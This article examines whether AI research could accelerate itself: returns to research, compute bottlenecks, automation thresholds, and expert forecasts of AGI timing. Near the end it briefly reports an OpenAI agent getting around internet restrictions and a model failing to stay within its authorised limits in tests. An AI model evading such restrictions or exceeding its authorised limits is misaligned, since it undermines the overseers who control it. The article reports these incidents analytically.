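Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity had been falling in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that steady progress therefore takes ever more research effort. AI research has probably also used up some of its easiest gains, which developers can discover only once. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and Hoffmann's correction of the balance between model size and data.

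But falling productivity doesn't refute Good, because it shows only that b is greater than zero, which is true in both columns of the table. The disputed quantity is a divided by b, often called the returns to research. It is the number of times software quality doubles each time total past research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if it is above 1. The two examples have returns of 1.2 and 0.8.

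When software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, the returns equal the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. The returns are 1 if both triple every year, and about 1.6 if quality triples while effort doubles. Tadepalli compares his own estimate of this ratio with earlier ones by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

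| Estimate | Basis | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | doubling times in several domains | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
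| Tadepalli (2026) | mainly the compute needed to run a model | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it, so the evidence is consistent with self-improvement either speeding up or fading. Forethought similarly puts the chance that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50%.

The ratios may also be too high for a company with a fixed set of chips. Tadepalli, for example, measures research effort by the number of staff, but they also had increasing computing power for experiments. If the extra chips produced some of the gains, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the ratio implies.

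### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Experiments need compute, and extra researchers may not make up for a shortage of it. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster. The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments.

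Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this disagreement into a standard formula. Useful research effort F depends on research compute K and on thinking by people or AI, L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

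An example based on OpenAI's 2024 spending shows how much depends on σ. Whitfill cites a report by The Information that the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute that year. If OpenAI divided its budget efficiently, compute had a weight of about 0.59. The table shows how much useful research effort would rise at that weight if AI multiplied the thinking while compute stayed the same.

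| Increase in thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 1.7 times | 6.7 times | 22 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.7 times | 17 times | 185 times |

If σ is above 1, the loop still accelerates when a is greater than b. If σ is exactly 1, it accelerates only when b is less than 0.41 × a, or about 0.25 when a is 0.6. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only when b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed human staff could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

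One study estimated σ, a measure of how easily thinking and compute can replace each other, from how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should shift strongly towards compute. The study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that thinking can replace compute quite easily and an explosion is possible.

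They then changed one assumption. Larger models may need larger experiments, so they counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could afford, instead of measuring its total research compute. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the leading models use 100 times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Under the new assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

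Better software wouldn't remove this limit, because it makes the experiments and the leading models more efficient by the same proportion. But AI systems might remove it if they became steadily better than people at predicting from a tiny experiment how a full-sized model would behave, because each chip could then support a growing number of useful experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also estimated many of the wages, and their staff counts include people who don't do research. The first estimate rests on somewhat better data, but it ignores the growing size of experiments,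 which is the main reason to expect a bottleneck.

A similar dispute concerns training compute, since the largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured depended on building larger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that this dependence may not be permanent. Developers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If their chip supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do.

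### When AI can do only some of the research

The simple equation assumes that AI can do every research task. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones emphasises that in practice the speed-up also depends on what share of the tasks AI can do and how well it does them. The equation also treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. To show the problem, Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does.

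Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

He estimates capability from METR's time horizons. The lengths of METR's tasks imply that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously needed people. After removing the horizon growth that came from more compute, he gets capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The efficiency returns are the 1.07 in the table of estimates. The compute needed for a fixed task has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has been growing about 2.4-fold.

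Both conditions hold at these central values, but the margins of error are wide. Tadepalli drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times, and both held in 49% of the draws, which he cautions is not the probability of an explosion. His firmer finding is that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limit, since it had the lower returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

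The capability estimate looks optimistic. Tadepalli assumes that METR's tidy software tasks are a fair sample of AI research and that AI can do any task shorter than its horizon, although models are much weaker at choosing research questions than at writing code. He also leaves out the compute that experiments need, and a shortage of it could stop the loop even if both of his conditions held.

### Chips, factories and money

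If software alone weren't enough to sustain the loop, AI could design better chips, and income from AI could pay for more of them. Forethought's subjective estimate is a 65% chance that improvements in chip technology alone would sustain an acceleration, and 80% for growth in chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors. In the model, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if AI took over further tasks quickly enough.

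These loops are broader than the software loop but slower. A company can copy new software to all its chips almost at once, whereas a new chip has to be made in a factory. If a new generation of chips takes one year to design and two years to test, manufacture and install, an AI that made the design instant would still leave a two-year cycle, which AI could shorten only by speeding up the physical work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also lists how fast researchers can run experiments as a possible limit. This matters most for chip materials and manufacturing, where an experiment can take a fixed amount of time however fast the researcher thinks.

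Chip supply, power supply and politics also limit these loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such delays don't prevent acceleration, but they make a sudden explosion through hardware much less likely than one through software.

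### Whether the loop already sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors published in September 2026, asks whether current AI meets the condition. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without more people or chips. The loop has that strength if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

returns to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability

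Cunningham and his co-authors set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third quantity, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. On past trends, tripling training compute raises a model's score by about 7 points, and they assume that algorithms three times as efficient would do the same.

The second quantity is the hardest to measure, so they calculate how large it would have to be. If tripling efficiency adds 7 points, those 7 points must triple research effort for the loop to keep its pace. The paper puts the threshold at about 15% more research effort per point, or nearly 17% if the gains compound. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

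The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in spring 2026, which works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort only 1.9-fold, and the loop would fade without more people or chips.

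Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the calculation above, a loop that weak would mean AI had made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. The gap between the two assessments could therefore come largely from how much one trusts staff reports.

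But an average over more than a year can hide a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. To meet the threshold over the whole 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers almost 12 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of that size in October's informal poll, but for a newer model. That model would presumably need an even larger gain to qualify. In a July note on an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

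The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall below it. If AI can improve only some of the algorithms used in training, the others would come to limit the gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit and leave the rest to people. In METR's tests on speeding up the training of a small language model, agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People's improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. A doubling in one company's rate of progress could therefore be temporary.

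Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead directly to general ability. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and the results of many of those skills are easy to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an acceleration limited to such skills as more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then advance quickly in software and mathematics while improving much more slowly at work with scarce data or unclear feedback. But it might use its narrow skills to discover a method that removes this gap, such as a way for models to keep learning efficiently after their release.

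## Surveys and forecasts: what experts expect

Nobody has measured the inputs of growth models precisely enough to calculate when AI will pass people in general ability, so forecasters rely partly on judgement. Some groups survey researchers, and others extrapolate trends such as the growth of METR's time horizons.

### Whether present methods are enough

In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. That question is narrower than whether incremental engineering is enough, because scaling alone excludes additions such as memory and tools. The survey came before AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad and proved open conjectures.

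The news site Cybernews put a broader question to 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, in a poll held between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods are enough, and 26.2% that they might be. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the poll can't establish which side has a majority. But it suggests that researchers are more evenly divided than the AAAI figure implies.

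Some researchers think AGI needs a breakthrough but don't think it is far away. In the same poll, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and 52.4% said that it needs a breakthrough, so at least 18% must have given both answers. Some answers are hard to reconcile, since about 23 people said that AGI already exists but only 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it.

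### Dates and the definitions behind them

AI Impacts runs the best-known survey on when AI will reach human level. It published its latest results in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses.

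The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of a standing panel that includes computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It published new forecast dates in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus is a website where members of the public submit forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published its latest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

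| Forecasters | Date of answers | What AI must be able to do | Median or likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | outdo 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
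| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | pass a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | pass harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | replace all of a company's human AI researchers | 2027 |

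The first two rows differ by 56 years, although the questions are nearly the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research institute RAND, says the second target also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts defines it by whether suitable machines "could be built", not whether employers would use them. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. People asked about occupations may picture an especially difficult one, such as surgery, while people asked about tasks may picture ordinary office work.

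Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. According to the RAND review, such differences can shift the forecast by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition of AGI.

To combine the answers, analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, then merge the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). If three people give a milestone a 90%, 30% and 20% chance of arriving by 2040, the average is 47% but the median is 30%. Choosing one over the other can shift the group's date by years.

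The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its median expert gave that an 80% chance. The date marks a 50% chance under that assumption, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (80% × 50%), and the date without the assumption would be later.

The institute can score a question with no objective test by asking experts to predict what a panel will say, but readers can easily misunderstand the answer. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, but an expert who was sure the scenario would not happen could still expect 23% of panelists to choose it. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

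Despite these problems, the forecasts have all moved toward earlier dates. AI Impacts' median date for AI being able to do every task was 2061 in its 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Metaculus forecasts fell from about 50 years away to about five, according to the RAND review. Earlier forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of progress, although the new dates could turn out to be too early.

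The AI Impacts date may also be later than the field's overall view. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples. But definitions and samples don't explain all the disagreement. The RAND review notes that people with similar training, at the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

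### The AI Futures Project's revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because they spread the remaining probability over many later years.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gives the new date for superintelligence as 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its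 software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

METR's study of Anthropic caused a larger change in November. Eli Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's own median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

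The group calculates from METR's central figures that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the version of the group's August model with the shortest timelines gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration at least that large by November. Such a surprising result should lower confidence in the model, but it is also a reason to check the measurement. The low end of METR's range gives a factor of only about 1.2, which would not have been very surprising.

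Lifland and colleagues tried several ways to project the new data:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in "research taste", which is skill at choosing promising experiments, gives a superhuman researcher between July and September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research its AI automates gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Running their full model and keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

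The last method gave a later date when the simulations also had to match a smaller acceleration in May. The results are fairly close together, but they aren't independent because they draw heavily on evidence from Anthropic. Outsiders can't see much of that evidence, which Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) identifies as a central weakness. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn their main conclusions.

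Others with short timelines are less confident. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### From human level to far above it

Few surveys cover how long AI will take to go from human level to far above it. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, respondents estimated the chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions once they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 10% within two years of that point and 60% within 30 years. Most respondents therefore thought a jump within two years unlikely, but they answered before AI had begun to do much AI research.

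The Cybernews poll included a separate question on superintelligence, defined as AI considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Only 5.9% of respondents said it already exists, compared with 22.3% who said the same of AGI. Another 20.6% expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter interval. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was about one year from full automation of coding to superintelligence, and Lifland's was about two. Their interval starts at an easier milestone than the AI Impacts survey's, since AI could automate coding long before it could do every task, so the forecasts differ even more than they appear to. The difference depends mostly on whether AI research would speed itself up, which is still unsettled in growth models.

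### How earlier forecasts turned out

No one has a track record at predicting AGI, because no forecast of it has resolved yet. Researchers can only check forecasts of smaller steps. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what happened and reported results from a separate forecasting survey, AI 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
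| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI 2025 survey) | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Combined revenue of leading AI companies (AI 2025 survey) | not given | about twice the forecast |

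Overall, they judged that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. By November, however, they calculated that progress was five months ahead of the scenario on the measure that matters most for self-improvement, which is how much AI speeds up its own development.

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, may have been wrong partly because the test was flawed. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model could score below 85% even if it were good at fixing software.

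The accuracy of *AI 2027*'s forecast for task length depends on which version one uses. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the *AI 2027* model, so that version was almost exactly right. But the horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published at the time, which contained an error.

Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability did well. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026. That month, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that specialised AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, with general models about six months behind. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating AI progress.

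Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon be testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes the term to mean AI that could fully or almost fully automate AI research, as well as most scientific research that people can do remotely. That date looks too early, since people at Anthropic were still making the most important contributions to model training in October 2026.

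### Why success on benchmarks says little about general ability

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about what it means. For example, two forecasters might both have predicted that AI would complete week-long tasks by late 2026. One thinks AI can replace researchers once it completes month-long tasks, and the other thinks it must complete tasks that would take a person a century. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would go from week-long to month-long tasks in about seven months and to century-long tasks in almost four years. The two forecasters' records are identical, so they give no reason to trust either date more.

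The AI Futures Project faces the same problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that no one knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. This speedup is closer to the outcome they want to predict, but harder to measure.

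Benchmark tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Using company data on real work, Naam found that AI could complete tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. By this standard, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* forecast were more than 100 times too long.

This is only partly a failure of the forecast, because *AI 2027* predicted performance on tasks like METR's and expected a gap between that and real work. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. But he found that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied. If that continues, even accurate benchmark forecasts will predict automated research too early.

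### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group calls for one, so if governments or companies followed its advice and AI arrived later, the delay wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong. Metaculus forecasters have to account for the chance of a pause in their dates. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that scientific work continues without major negative disruption, which leaves unclear whether a deliberate pause would count as a disruption. Some of the difference between these forecasts may come from their assumptions about a slowdown rather than from disagreement about the technology.

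AI companies did pause some work in 2026. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September it paused other training and use of its most capable models after one of its agents got around internet restrictions. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. But Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Pauses of this length would push a forecast back by weeks or months, whereas halving the pace of the whole industry would double the remaining time.

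Companies have also taken steps that could make a longer slowdown easier to arrange. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to pace its progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei later set out five elements that AI legislation should include. OpenAI published figures on how well its pretrained models predict text and proposed using them to track progress. It also agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. Better monitoring doesn't slow anyone down by itself, but it could help companies check that their rivals were slowing down.

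*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Companies and governments may not act on that view, however, and few forecasters publish separate dates for a world with a slowdown and one without. AI systems may not yet be able to supply such forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on questions about what would happen under a stated condition than on ordinary ones.
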